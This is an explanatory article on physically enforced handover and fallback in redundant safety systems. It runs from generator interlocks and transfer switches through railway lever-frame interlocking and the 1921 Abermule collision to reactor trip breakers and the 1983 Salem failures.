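# Physically enforced fallback and handover of control in redundant safety-critical systems

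## What it means to enforce a handover physically

Many safety-critical systems have redundancy, meaning that more than one component can do the same job. A hospital has a generator to back up the mains supply, and an airliner has more than one flight computer. The fallback is the component or mode that takes control when the primary one fails or turns out to be unsafe, and the handover is the passing of control from one to the other. In much modern equipment, a program carries out the handover. In some systems, the handover is instead physically enforced, meaning that a locking bar, a spring, gravity, a valve or a fixed circuit determines which controller may act and in what order, and no program can override it.

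The household generator interlock is one of the simplest examples. It has two plates on the front of a breaker panel. The back plate is fixed, and the front plate slides between the main breaker, which connects the house to the grid, and a second breaker wired to a portable generator. When either breaker is on, the sliding plate blocks the other from being switched on. Generator InterLock Technologies (2024), in *InterLock Kit K-9010*, tells the installer to check that both breakers cannot be turned on together, even under moderate pressure.

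A generator that supplies a building with its main breaker closed also feeds the street line, a hazard called backfeed. The transformer that normally steps the voltage down for the building then steps it up for the line. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, a petrol station in Puerto Rico ran its pumps from a portable generator and left the main breaker closed. Nearby, the leader of a tree-trimming crew was inspecting a fallen 4,000-volt line that everyone believed dead. He backed into it and was killed; the power company later measured 2,400 volts on it. *Tree Trimmer Crew Leader Dies When He Contacts Energized Powerline*, a report by the US occupational safety institute NIOSH, recommends a public campaign to remind people about the main breaker. It also recommends that wherever people use portable generators, they have disconnect devices, preferably automatic, which do not depend on anyone remembering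 the campaign.

A handover must keep one controller in charge at a time, follow a fixed order of steps, and finish. The plate guarantees that only one source feeds the house, but it enforces little of the order. The maker's instructions are to turn off the main breaker and then the branch circuits, slide the plate, start the generator, turn on the generator breaker, and then turn on the essential circuits one by one. Switching back reverses these steps. The plate ensures only that the main breaker goes off before the generator breaker goes on, so a householder can still leave every circuit connected and overload the generator.

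The plate does not complete the handover. If someone opens the main breaker and then cannot start the generator, the house has no power even though the interlock is working correctly. Interlocks typically have this limitation because they only make one action impossible until another is complete, or while another is in force. Something else has to carry out the actions. Railway signalling used interlocks long before houses had breakers. An interlock also has to stay in place to work, and on kits that mount on the panel cover, removing the cover removes the interlock.

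### Switching with a gap or with an overlap

*Automatic Transfer Equipment* (2008), a guide for US military installations by the Tri-Service Electrical Working Group, describes how an automatic transfer switch works. The switch detects that the mains has failed, signals the generator to start, waits until the generator reaches its proper voltage and frequency, and moves the load across. When the mains returns, the switch moves the load back and shuts the engine down. It should draw its operating power from the source it is transferring to, since the other may be dead. Because all power to the load passes through the switch, its failure can leave a building without power even while the generator is running properly, unless the designers added a manual option or a bypass.

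Transfer switches come in two types. A break-before-make switch opens the old connection and then closes the new one, which leaves the load without power for a few milliseconds to several seconds. A make-before-break switch closes the new connection first, so both sources briefly feed the load together.

The gap is a nuisance, but it is partly necessary for physical reasons. Contacts that open under load draw an electric arc, which must go out before the other contacts close, or the two sources will short together. A running motor cut off from its supply also keeps generating voltage for a second or two. The Working Group advises waiting until this voltage falls below a quarter of normal, and recommends a delay of 5 to 10 seconds to be conservative.

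Overlap removes the gap, but the two sources must run in step, so the equipment has to control the generator's speed and phase relative to the grid. A fault in the switch can also leave both sources connected, which is what the household plate prevents. The US National Electrical Code, in the older text reproduced in Solar365's *Optional Standby Systems*, requires transfer equipment to prevent "inadvertent interconnection" of the two supplies in any operation. Some utilities never allow overlap with emergency generators.

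Overlap is possible only while both sources are working. When the mains has failed, the switch has to fall back on break-before-make, so a smooth handover is available for planned changes and tests but not for the emergency the generator was bought to cover. The Working Group notes that a routine test moves the load from one live source to another, while a real failure puts a dead load onto the generator, with a surge of current as everything restarts. Testing for those conditions requires cutting the power.

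### Failing safe and carrying on

A system is fail-safe if the failures its designers expect lead to a state they chose in advance as safe. It is fail-operational if its function continues after a failure. A fail-safe design is enough where stopping is safe, as with most machine tools. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state, so its controls have to be fail-operational.

Practitioners use both words loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) list many papers on automated driving that use the terms without defining them, and note that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, doesn't define them either. Published definitions of "fail-operational" differ. Some require the system to keep working normally after a fault, so that a car on a motorway could still drive home, while others require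 it to work only long enough to reach a safe state, for example by pulling over.

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), "fail-safe" is meaningful only for a stated failure, because a device can be safe under one kind of failure and dangerous under another. The failure must also lead directly to safety. If safety depends on a backup system starting up, the IAEA does not count the design as fail-safe. On that reading, a hospital whose generator starts when the mains fails is not fail-safe against losing the mains, even if the generator is very reliable.

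The direct kind usually works by de-energising to trip, so power holds the system in its normal state and loss of power starts the safety action. Kenexis (2023), a process-safety consultancy, describes a common arrangement in which air pressure holds a device in its working position against a spring. Cutting off the air lets the spring drive the process to safety. Movable bridges use the same idea with electricity. *Fail-Safe Control Systems for Heavy Movable Structures* (VanDeRee, 2016) cites the American highway officials' rule that springs must hold a bridge's motor brakes on and current must release them, so a power cut stops the span.

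The final element is the last device before the physical process, such as a valve, breaker or actuator, and designers must decide which way it should fail. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), Los Alamos National Laboratory's guidance for its engineers, gives the example of a heat exchanger in which high temperature is the danger. A valve that admits steam should close when its air supply fails, while one that admits refrigerant should open.

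Even with the right spring on the valve, the loop can fail unsafely. Suppose the temperature transmitter's signal gets stronger as the exchanger gets hotter. If the signal is lost, the controller treats the exchanger as very cold and adds heat, and the high-temperature alarm does not sound. The spring does not act because the valve still has its air supply and command signal. LANL recommends a transmitter whose signal gets weaker as the temperature rises, so that the controller treats a lost signal as overheating.

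De-energising to trip also has a drawback, because any blown fuse or broken wire can stop the process. Kenexis notes that designers may choose to energise to trip instead where such nuisance shutdowns do real harm. The trip then works only if power is available during the emergency.

### Degrees of enforcement

Handovers differ in what has to go wrong before the order breaks. Roughly, from the firmest to the weakest:

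| What imposes the order | Example | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: solid parts block one another | The generator plate; the mechanical link between the forward and reverse contactors (heavy-duty switches) of a bridge motor | Breakage, wear, removal of the part |
| Stored energy: a spring, weight or pressure acts once released | Spring-set bridge brakes | Jamming, a weakened spring, a release signal that never comes |
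| Fixed circuit: wiring and relays | An overspeed switch that cuts the current to the brakes | Welded contacts, short circuits, rewiring |
| Software on separate hardware | A dedicated controller that runs the machinery while the operator's display computer only supervises | Program errors, unpredictable electronic faults, shared power or data |
| Software on the same processor | A rule against opening the span before the gates close, inside the program that also drives the span | Anything that halts or corrupts that processor |

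The large difference is between the fixed circuit and the first kind of software. When a relay loses its current, a spring pulls its contacts back to a known position, so an engineer can work through the consequences on paper. By contrast, VanDeRee observes that electronic devices do not necessarily fail to "off", and LANL warns that some digital controllers fail unpredictably and that some combinations of settings can make them act unsafely when power comes back.

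Late one evening in August 2005, the programmable controllers on the Hood Canal Bridge in Washington State switched on their outputs with no operator present and no command given. Warning lights flashed, the locks at the west end of the draw span rotated open, and the drive motors pushed against a load they could not turn until they burned out. The bridge tender could not regain control from either tower. About two hours after the trouble began, he ended it by turning the key switches on the primary controller and its backup to "halt". The redundant controller had given no protection. Nobody could reproduce the fault, but VanDeRee thinks a hardware or firmware failure is more likely than an error in the control program, with a power surge as a possible trigger. The highway officials' rules that VanDeRee lists include a relay circuit that removes power from the controller's inputs and outputs,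 which puts a fixed circuit between the program and the motors.

The nuclear industry has a scale of its own, and it measures something slightly different. The IAEA document starts from what any safety device needs in order to change state: a signal to begin, a force to make the change, and a means to keep going afterwards. A device is passive if it has all three within itself. The document then sets out four categories:

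- Category A has no moving parts and no moving fluid. The metal cladding around nuclear fuel is an example.
- Category B allows moving fluid, such as cooling water that circulates only because heat makes it rise.
- Category C allows moving parts as well, for instance a spring-loaded relief valve that the pressure itself pushes open.
- Category D allows an external signal to start the action, after which natural forces finish it. The IAEA calls this "passive execution/active initiation". Reactor control rods that fall under gravity once a trip circuit lets go of them belong here.

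The categories are still current. The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) calls the 1991 document the most common reference for classifying passive systems. However, the 2023 definition of a passive system allows manual initiation, which the 1991 text excludes from category D.

Category D matters most for handover because it separates the decision from the act. A computer may decide when to release the rods, and may wrongly fail to release them, but it does not have to supply the force that moves them. The IAEA scale is less helpful for the decision itself, since a relay and a computer that release the same rod can both fall under category D, though they are on different rows of the table above. The generator plate also fits the categories awkwardly. While it blocks a breaker, it is a passive, static barrier, similar to category A. The transfer is not passive,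 because a person has to move the plate, and the 1991 text does not accept manual action even in category D.

Passive devices are not necessarily reliable. During the drafting of the 1991 text, experts disagreed over whether check valves, simple flaps that let fluid flow only one way, worked dependably enough to be called passive. They agreed to define passivity by principle of operation and treat reliability as a separate question.

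### Voting, and failures that redundant channels share

When several channels measure the same thing, something has to combine them. Voting does this by a rule such as two out of three, or by taking the middle value. Two out of three is popular because one dead channel cannot block a necessary shutdown and one faulty channel cannot cause a needless one. A middle-value selector needs no computer. LANL gives a design with four selector relays, two that pass on the higher of two signals and two that pass on the lower. For signals a, b and c the output is

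max( min(a, b), min( max(a, b), c ) )

which is always the middle one. An alarm on each transmitter sounds if its signal strays too far from that output.

Now suppose that each of three channels fails on 1% of the occasions when the system needs it, so p = 0.01. A two-out-of-three vote fails when two or more channels fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298

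or about 0.03%. Redundancy has made the system more than thirty times as dependable as one channel.

The channels may not be independent. They may share a power supply, a design flaw, a damp room or a technician who calibrates all three wrongly. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several redundant components. The standard simple model splits each channel's failures into an independent part and a shared part, and calls the shared fraction β. If β is 5% and a shared failure disables all three channels, the shared part contributes 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. The independent part shrinks slightly, to about 0.027%. The total is roughly 0.08%, so the system is now only 13 times as dependable as one channel, and most of the remaining risk comes from shared failures.

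Making each channel more reliable does not solve this problem. If each channel's failure rate is cut to 0.1%, the independent part falls about a hundredfold, but the shared part falls only tenfold and is then more than 18 times as large. Under this model, voting cannot improve on a single channel by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 20 when β is 5%.

A β of 5% may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and shared. The industry's 2013 data handbook had put β between 5% and 7% for the main types of safety equipment, but Hauge and colleagues suggest 11% to 20%. For the transmitters that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, the figure rises from 6% to 15%. At 15%, the voted system in the example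 fails about 0.17% of the time, which is only six times better than one channel. These figures are averages, and some installations recorded no shared failures for certain equipment while others recorded a great many, so a designer who takes β from a handbook is guessing at the value for a particular plant.

The calculation also excludes everything after the vote. If all three channels command a single valve that sticks once in a thousand demands, the valve adds 0.1% to the probability of failure on demand, more than the whole voted system contributed at a β of 5%.

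## Railway lever frames, tokens and trapped keys, 1843 to the 1920s

The final elements at a railway junction are its points, the movable rails that steer a train onto one line or another, and its signals, which show the driver whether to go. On the earliest railways a man walked to each set of points and moved it by hand. This was slow, but he could see whether the rails had closed properly and whether a train was standing on them. As traffic grew, companies saved labour by running rods and wires from the points and signals to a row of levers in one raised cabin.

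J. B. Calvert's *Principles of Interlocking* (2004) lists the dangers this brought. A signalman could pull the wrong lever because it was not obvious which lever went with which signal. He could no longer see whether distant points had closed. If the cabin needed two men, they could work against each other. Railroad Gazette's *A Historical Sketch of Railroad Signaling* (1894) attributes many fatal collisions to signalmen in such cabins who gave conflicting signals or set conflicting points.

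### Points first, signals second

At Bricklayers' Arms Junction in London, the signalman worked his signals by pressing stirrups with his feet, and when he lifted a foot, gravity returned that signal to stop. In 1843 the engineer Charles Hutton Gregory linked the stirrups so that pressing one blocked any other that conflicted with it. The point levers stood on the same platform but were not connected to the stirrups, so a signalman could still clear the signal for one line with the points set for another.

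According to the Kaipara and Waitemata Echo's *Interlocking Points and Signals* (1914), this happened at the same junction in 1855, when the signalman cleared a train for the Brighton line and it went off towards Croydon. Nobody was hurt. John Saxby heard of the incident, spent a year on a remedy and patented it on 24 June 1856. The newspaper, writing after his death, says the leading principle was that the points should "dominate the signals". That overstates what his first frame did. As Calvert describes it, one pull moved the points and the matching signal together.

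Richard Rapier's *On the Fixed Signals of Railways* (1874), a paper by an engineer who had designed a lever frame, explains that moving points and signals together was not enough, because one sometimes moved without the other. Rapier therefore distinguishes points and signals that are merely "connected", or coupled to move at the same time, from those that are "interlocked". In an interlocked frame, a signal cannot begin to clear until the points have finished moving, and the points cannot begin to move until every signal that concerns them is fully back at danger.

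By that definition, interlocking is older than Saxby's patent. At East Retford in 1852, someone had signalled a train to start while the points ahead of it were open. The points were close to the signal post, so the railway ran a flat bar from the points past the foot of the post and extended the signal's vertical rod down to meet it. The bar had one hole, which lay under the rod when the points were set for the main line, allowing the signal to clear. If the points were set the other way, the rod hit solid metal. Once through the hole, the rod also held the bar in place, so the points could not move until the signal returned to danger. In 1855, Pierre-Auguste Vignier installed rod-and-hole frames at four junctions in France.

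In 1859 the government inspector Colonel Yolland refused to approve a new layout at Willesden Junction until its points and signals were interlocked. Austin Chambers, working with the signal makers Stevens and Sons, supplied a frame in which each point lever slid a plate under the signal stirrups. Holes in the plate let the safe signals clear, and the solid metal blocked the others. Calvert calls this the first interlocking in the modern sense, although the bar at East Retford had enforced the same order of operation seven years earlier. Willesden was new in that an inspector made interlocking a condition of opening the junction.

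Interlocking then spread quickly but unevenly. The London and North Western Railway had about 13,000 levers by 1873, but that year Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson was still asking Parliament to press for wider use of interlocking (Hansard, *Railway Accidents*, 1873). Rapier put the cost of interlocking and its accompanying telegraph at about £240 a mile, or 0.6% of what the railways had cost to build. He thought the two together would probably have prevented more than half the accidents of recent years, though he had an interest in saying so. He also complained that railways took the locks out of their frames during race meetings and fairs, and he wanted this "not only prohibited but prevented".

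### How tappet locking works

Tappet locking, which James Deakin of Stevens and Sons invented in 1870, became the standard design in Britain. Each lever is either normal, when it is back in the frame, or reversed, when the signalman has pulled it forward. The lever slides a flat steel blade with notches in its edges. Bars lie across the blades, can only slide sideways, and carry wedge-shaped blocks, called tappets or dogs, that fit the notches.

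Suppose levers 1 and 2 work signals that must never be clear together. A bar with a dog at each end lies between their blades. The bar is slightly too long to fit between the blades' plain edges, so one end must always sit in a notch.

1. With both levers normal, there is a notch opposite each dog, and either lever can move.
2. The signalman pulls lever 1. The sloping side of its notch pushes the dog out, and the bar slides towards blade 2.
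3. The dog at the far end enters the notch in blade 2.
4. Lever 1 continues its stroke, and the plain edge of its blade now lies against the first dog, so the bar cannot slide back.
5. If the signalman tries lever 2, the notch presses against a dog that has nowhere to go, and the lever stays where it is.

The same bar would have held lever 1 if he had pulled lever 2 first. In general, if lever A locks lever B, then lever B locks lever A. Swapping the two halves of the statement of the first lock, then changing each "normal" to "reversed" and each "reversed" to "normal", gives the second lock. For example, "1 reversed locks 2 normal" becomes "2 normal locks 1 reversed", and then "2 reversed locks 1 normal".

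The recipe gives a less obvious result for a home signal, where trains must stop, and the distant signal that gives drivers early warning of it. The distant must not clear while the home is at stop. If the home is lever 2 and the distant is lever 1, then 2 normal locks 1 normal. The recipe turns this into 1 reversed locks 2 reversed, so the signalman cannot put the home signal back to stop while the distant still shows clear. The second rule is the contrapositive of the first, since "if 2 is normal, 1 is normal" means the same as "if 1 is reversed, 2 is reversed". One piece of metal enforces both rules, so the designer only has to consider each pair of levers once.

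Conditional locking makes two levers exclude each other only when a third lever is in a particular position. The third lever carries a movable piece that can fill the gap between two dogs. In Calvert's example, lever 2 controls the locking between levers 1 and 3. When lever 2 is normal, the piece fills the gap, and levers 1 and 3 exclude each other. When lever 2 is reversed, the gap is open and both can move freely. Junctions with many routes relied heavily on conditional locking because two movements may conflict only when the points are set one way.

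### Locking in the first motion, unlocking in the last

The locks have to hold during a lever's stroke as well as at its ends, so a lever has to lock whatever it locks in the first part of the stroke and release whatever it releases only in the last part. If pulling lever 1 locked lever 2 only halfway through the stroke, a signalman could start both, and each would be partly over before either lock took effect. If a point lever released its signal's lever halfway through the stroke, the signal could be cleared while the points were still half open.

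Michael Lane's frame of 1865 moved its locking by a screw, in proportion to the lever's travel. According to Calvert, pulling two conflicting levers at once would at best have jammed the frame. Chambers's plates had a related weakness. The rod of a signal that depended on ten or twelve sets of points had to pass through that many plates, and if only the last plate blocked it, the signal could move a considerable distance before stopping.

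Until it wears, tappet locking meets the rule fairly well, because the blade travels much further than it needs to push a dog out of its notch. A lever six or seven feet long gives the signalman a great deal of leverage over the locks beneath the floor. Rapier reports that men frequently damaged the locks, and that worn locks often held levers imperfectly. *The New Lever Locking Frame, 1888*, a catalogue description from Saxby's firm, quotes a textbook by Barry on two dangers that "were found serious in practice". Points could shift out of their exact position while their signal was clear, or a signal could clear before its points had quite closed.

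The solution was to work the locking from the catch handle. Each lever has a spring catch that holds it at either end of its stroke, and the signalman squeezes a handle to release the catch. In the frame Saxby's firm was selling by 1874, squeezing the handle moved the locking through the first half of its travel. The locking stayed still while the lever swung over, then completed its travel when the signalman let go of the handle at the far end. All the locking therefore took place before the lever moved, and all the unlocking after it had stopped. If the lever was locked, the signalman could not squeeze the handle, and he had much less leverage on the locking with his hand on the handle than with his weight on the lever.

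### A junction with five levers

Calvert works through a small junction where a branch leaves a main line. Lever 5 moves the points, which lie for the main line when it is normal and for the branch when it is reversed. Levers 1 and 2 clear the signals for trains going onto the main line and the branch respectively. Levers 3 and 4 do the same for trains coming back from them. Designers record the locks in a table called a locking sheet, and the one for this junction reads:

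- Lever 1 reversed locks 2, 3, 4 and 5 normal.
- Lever 2 reversed locks 3 and 4 normal, and 5 reversed.
- Lever 3 reversed locks 5 normal.
- Lever 4 reversed locks 5 reversed.

Five levers with two positions each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, of which six are permitted. When lever 5 is normal, levers 2 and 4 must also be normal, because both need lever 5 reversed. Levers 1 and 3 cannot both be reversed, so there are three possibilities: neither, 1 alone or 3 alone. When lever 5 is reversed, levers 1 and 3 must be normal, and levers 2 and 4 cannot both be reversed, which gives three more.

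| Levers reversed | Points lie for | Signal clear | Levers that can move next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Main line | None | 1, 3, 5 |
| 1 | Main line | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Main line | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Branch | None | 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 and 2 | Branch | 2 | 2 |
| 5 and 4 | Branch | 4 | 4 |

The last column gives the order of moves. Suppose a train has just gone onto the main line under signal 1, and the next one is for the branch. The signalman has to restore lever 1, then reverse lever 5, then reverse lever 2. Of the six possible orders, only this one works. Starting with lever 5 or lever 2 would leave that lever reversed together with lever 1, and neither combination is in the table. Reversing lever 2 straight after restoring lever 1 would clear the branch signal with the points still set for the main line.

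Every change of route passes through the first and fourth rows, where all the signals are at stop, much like a break-before-make transfer switch. As with the generator plate, nothing forces the signalman to complete the change. If he walks away after restoring lever 1, trains wait, which is safe on a railway as long as the drivers stop at the signals.

The sheet contains nine locks, one for each pair of the five levers except 3 and 4. Those two need no lock between them because they require the points in opposite positions and so cannot both be reversed. For the same reason, the locks between 1 and 2, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3 could be removed and the same six combinations would remain, but these locks are useful as backups. If the lock between lever 2 and the points wore out, the lock between levers 1 and 2 would still stop both signals from clearing together.

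Considering levers in pairs makes large frames manageable. Rapier's 80-lever frame at Lincoln had about 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations of lever positions but only 3,160 pairs of levers, and he locked it with 27 moving pieces.

### Checking the track as well as the levers

The interlocking in a lever frame ensures only that the levers are in a permitted combination. The points may be hundreds of yards away at the end of a rod. If the rod breaks, the lever still moves, the frame still releases the signal, and the points stay where they were. *Mechanical locking*, a short guide to the principles, gives the remedy as a rule that a lever's position must never be taken as proof that the equipment on the ground has followed it.

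The frame also could not detect a passing train. Rapier says that interlocking made signalmen so confident that they began to reverse points before the whole train had cleared them, which sent the rear carriages down another line or off the rails. In 1867 Livesey and Edwards introduced a 12-foot bar that lay beside the rail just below the level of the wheels. The points could not move until this bar rose, and it could not rise with a wheel above it.

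Two years later Saxby and Farmer gave the bar its own lever. The design later gained a bolt that enters a hole in a cross-piece between the movable rails, and the bolt fits only if the points have closed fully one way or the other. This device is called the facing point lock, after facing points, where the line divides ahead of an approaching train.

Calvert suggests adding the bolt to the junction as lever 6. Signals 1 and 2 then need the bolt in, while signals 3 and 4, for trains running through the points the other way, do not. The four earlier combinations without signal 1 or 2 can each have the bolt in or out, which makes eight, and signals 1 and 2 add one each, so 10 of 64 combinations are permitted. The bolt can hold the points either way, so no combination of levers 5 and 6 is forbidden in itself, but the frame prevents lever 5 from moving while lever 6 is reversed. Changing from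 signal 1 to signal 2 now takes five moves, because the bolt must come out before the points move and go back in afterwards.

The bolt could still lock the points in the wrong position. If the rod to the points had broken, the signalman could withdraw the bolt, pull the point lever without moving the points, and put the bolt back into the same hole. Rapier's solution was a T-shaped opening and a bolt shaped differently at each end, so that the bolt would enter fully only if the points lay the way the signalman intended. The more usual solution was detection, which C. F. Whitworth had invented in 1853. The signal wire passes through a slide that the points themselves move, so the signal cannot clear with the points in the wrong position. *Mechanical locking* describes an arrangement in which the two movable rails and the bolt each drive a separate slide, and the signal clears only when all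 three slides line up.

With detection, the points hold the signal at stop whatever the position of their lever. Detection does not show whether a train is standing on the line. Track circuits, which detect a train electrically through the rails, later replaced the long bar. Relays and then computers also took over the locking.

### An order carried by an object

A lever frame controls only what its rods and wires can reach. On a single line between two stations, trains run both ways over the same rails, and each end has its own signalman. Railways therefore gave the driver a token, an object he had to carry to enter the section.

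The line through Abermule in mid-Wales had used one version, the electric tablet, since 1890. The Ministry of Transport's accident report (1921), by the inspector J. W. Pringle, describes how it worked. Each section had a pair of electrically linked instruments, one at each end, holding a stock of metal tablets. A man could take a tablet out only with the cooperation of his colleague at the other end. Removing it broke the circuit, so neither instrument would release another until someone returned the first to either instrument. Tablets for neighbouring sections had differently shaped holes, so a tablet would not fit into the wrong instrument, and each tablet had the names of its two stations in raised letters.

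The instruments physically prevented more than one tablet for a section from being out at a time. A rule, which people had to follow, prohibited trains from entering the section without that tablet. As long as they followed it, at most one train could be in the section.

Trapped keys apply the same idea to machinery, with a lock at each step. Paul Bouré devised locks of this kind for French railways in the 1890s, but railways had used key locks earlier. *Étude sur la concentration et l'enclenchement des leviers des aiguilles et signaux* (1880) lists Annett's safety lock among its interlocking devices. In the early 20th century, engineers including James Harry Castell in England and R. L. Kirk in America adapted the principle to electrical switchgear.

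For example, one key can fit both the breaker and the door of a high-voltage enclosure. The breaker's lock traps the key while the breaker is on. To free it, the worker must open the breaker and turn the key, which pushes out a bolt that holds the breaker open. The key then opens the door, whose lock traps it until someone closes and locks the door. Some door locks also release a second key for the worker to take inside, and the first key cannot come out until the second is returned. The locks therefore enforce the order breaker off, door open, door shut, breaker on, without any wiring between them, provided nobody has a duplicate key.

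A trapped key has to turn in the next lock, so the wrong key does nothing. A locomotive driver hung the tablet, in its holder, on a hook. The tablet did not have to fit anything on the locomotive, so reading it was the only way to check that it was the right one.

### Abermule, 26 January 1921

Two passenger trains were due to pass at Abermule that day: a slow train from Montgomery, to the north-east, and an express from Newtown, to the south-west. The tablet instruments were in a room beside the booking office, away from the signal box. Only the stationmaster and the signalmen were authorised to use them, but a 17-year-old porter, Rogers, and a 15-year-old clerk, Thompson, often did too. The regular stationmaster was on holiday, and a relief man, Lewis, was in charge.

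At 11.52 the signalman accepted the slow train from Montgomery. At 11.56 Newtown offered the express, and Rogers released a tablet for it. He used the instrument correctly, but he told neither Lewis nor the signalman. He then went to the far end of the station to set the points for the express. The express left Newtown at 11.59, and nobody was in the instrument room to hear the bell.

The slow train came in at about 12.02. Thompson took its tablet, which was for the section it had just left, and handed it to Lewis. By Thompson's account, he asked Lewis to change it, but Lewis understood him to say that it was the tablet for the next section. Lewis ran along the platform and gave it to the fireman without looking at it. The driver, who was oiling the engine, did not look at it either. The train left still carrying the Montgomery tablet and met the express head-on about a mile down the line.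 Seventeen people died and 36 were injured. The fireman of the express survived and crawled under the wreckage to look for the tablets. He found both, and the express had been carrying the right one.

The instruments had worked throughout. If Lewis had tried to draw a Newtown tablet for the slow train, the instrument would not have released one, because the express already had one. Its indicator also showed that a tablet was out for a train coming the other way. Nobody tried the instrument or looked at the indicator. Rogers could not move the lever for his points, which was locked because the signal box had not released it, and he wondered whether a rod had broken. Then he saw Lewis waving the train away, assumed that the trains were now to pass at Newtown, and cleared the last signal for the slow train himself.

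That signal could clear because nothing connected it to the tablets. Pringle considered giving each section's tablets a different colour but rejected the idea, because colour doesn't help if neither the man handing over the tablet nor the man taking it looks. Moving the instruments into the signal boxes would probably have prevented this collision, but the company had already had a head-on collision on a section with its instruments in the boxes. Pringle dates that collision to January 1917, but it was probably the one at Parkhall in January 1918, on which the Board of Trade (1918) reported. His main recommendation was an electrical lock between the tablets and the signal at the entrance to each section, so that the signal could not clear until a tablet for that section was out of its instrument. At Abermule, the signal would have stayed at danger because the Newtown tablet was already on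 the express.

Pringle did not propose to require the lock at every single-line station, because the record of tablet working was so good. In February 1921 the transport minister told Parliament that the Cambrian Railways had had only one other single-line accident since introducing electric tablets (Hansard, 1921). Pringle also noted that the lock would help only if drivers obeyed the signals.

Drivers did not always manage to stop at a danger signal. The Railway Work, Life & Death project's *Railway staff & the 1921 Abermule disaster* describes a collision at Forden, on the same railway, in November 1904. The stationmaster had put a goods train on the line that a passenger train was due to use, and he protected it with a signal at danger. In the fog, the passenger crew saw the signal too late to stop. A train may also be physically unable to stop, as in the runaway and head-on collision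 at Talerddig on 21 October 2024. RAIL's *Abermule 1921 and a head-on collision on Cambrian single line* (2024) places that collision 17 miles from Abermule on the same line.

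## Reactor shutdown and its hardwired backups, 1950s to 2026

Shutting down a reactor depends on fewer people than stopping a train with a danger signal, which works only if the driver obeys it and the brakes hold. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of nuclear power plant, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing rods above the fuel while the reactor runs. When the current stops, gravity pulls the rods into the fuel and the chain reaction dies away. Power reactors have worked this way since the 1950s, and operators call such a shutdown a trip or a scram.

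### From a sensor to a falling rod

*Westinghouse RPS System Description* describes the chain of equipment that shuts down a reactor made by Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, if, for example, the pressure of the cooling water gets too high.

1. Four sensors measure the pressure, each in a channel of its own.
2. In each channel, an electronic switch called a bistable changes state when the reading passes a fixed limit.
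3. Every bistable signals two separate sets of logic circuits, train A and train B. Each train works out for itself whether at least two of the four channels have passed the limit.
4. If they have, each train removes the voltage from a coil on its own trip breaker, a heavy switch in the power supply to the rod magnets.
5. The two breakers sit one after the other in that supply, so either of them cuts the current by opening.
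6. The magnets let go, and between 40 and 60 clusters of rods drop into the core.

The same logic applies different voting rules to other measurements. A high water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the coolant's pressure, needs two votes out of three to trip the reactor. The detectors that guard against a runaway start need only one out of two, presumably because a needless trip matters little before the plant is making electricity.

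The design de-energises to trip in two places. Losing voltage at the coil opens the breaker, and losing current at the magnets drops the rods. A broken wire or a blackout therefore trips the reactor just as a command would. The dangerous failures leave the power on. An output card may keep feeding the coil after the logic has signalled a trip, or the breaker may stay shut after its coil has lost power. Because two breakers are wired in series, the reactor can still trip after one such failure, but not after two at once.

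### Two devices on one breaker

A latch holds the breaker closed against a spring until something lifts a trip bar. In Westinghouse breakers, two devices can lift it. The undervoltage attachment has a coil that restrains a small spring-driven latch while it has voltage. When the coil loses voltage, this smaller latch moves up and lifts the bar. The shunt coil, by contrast, trips the breaker when it receives current.

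| | Undervoltage attachment | Shunt coil |
|---|---|---|
| In normal operation | Energised at 48 volts | Dead |
| Opens the breaker when | Its voltage disappears | It receives 125 volts from a battery-backed supply |
| If its own supply fails | The reactor trips | It cannot trip the reactor |
| Mechanism | A complex latch | Somewhat simpler |
| Heating | Constant | None while idle |

Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, compared the undervoltage attachment with the shunt coil for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The undervoltage attachment did worse in service, although it is safer in theory because it needs no power to act. Houston attributes more than 70% of the known trip breaker failures to it, whereas shunt coils had a very good record in the breakers that distribute power around nuclear plants.

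The attachment acts when it loses power, so its spring must supply all the energy to move the trip bar. According to the minutes of a May 1983 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's outside reviewers, the attachment delivered only slightly more torque than the trip bar needed (ACRS, 1983). The manufacturers had considered their breakers reliable because industry had used them for so long, but most of that experience was with the shunt coil.

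At Salem, a two-reactor plant in New Jersey, the automatic protection system operated only the undervoltage attachment. The operator's trip switch operated both devices.

### Salem, 22 and 25 February 1983

On 22 February, Salem Unit 1 was starting up and at 20% of full power when it lost one of its electrical supplies during a changeover. The water level fell in the steam generators, where the reactor's heat boils water for the turbine. A low level means that the reactor may soon have no way to shed its heat. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened.

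An operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a risk analysis of the two events. The crew were already reacting to the falling water level. The handle of the trip switch came off the board, and the operator had to put it back before the switch would work. Because the manual trip came so soon after the automatic signal, nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed, and the plant restarted.

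Three days later, at 12% power, the water level fell again and both breakers again stayed shut. An alarm showed that the protection system had signalled a trip, but the operators checked the state of the plant themselves before using the manual trip switch. The NRC's later analysis gives the delay as 25 seconds, while its *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued on the day of the failure, gives about 30. The manual trip worked because it energised the shunt coils.

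The operators took about half an hour to realise that the protection system had failed. They had doubted the alarm with some reason, since later tests confirmed that a signal shorter than about 10 milliseconds could set it off without tripping the reactor. Their written procedure had no instruction to trip the reactor on the alarm alone, and those the NRC interviewed could not say whether a red light on the panel meant that the system had sent a trip signal or that a breaker had opened.

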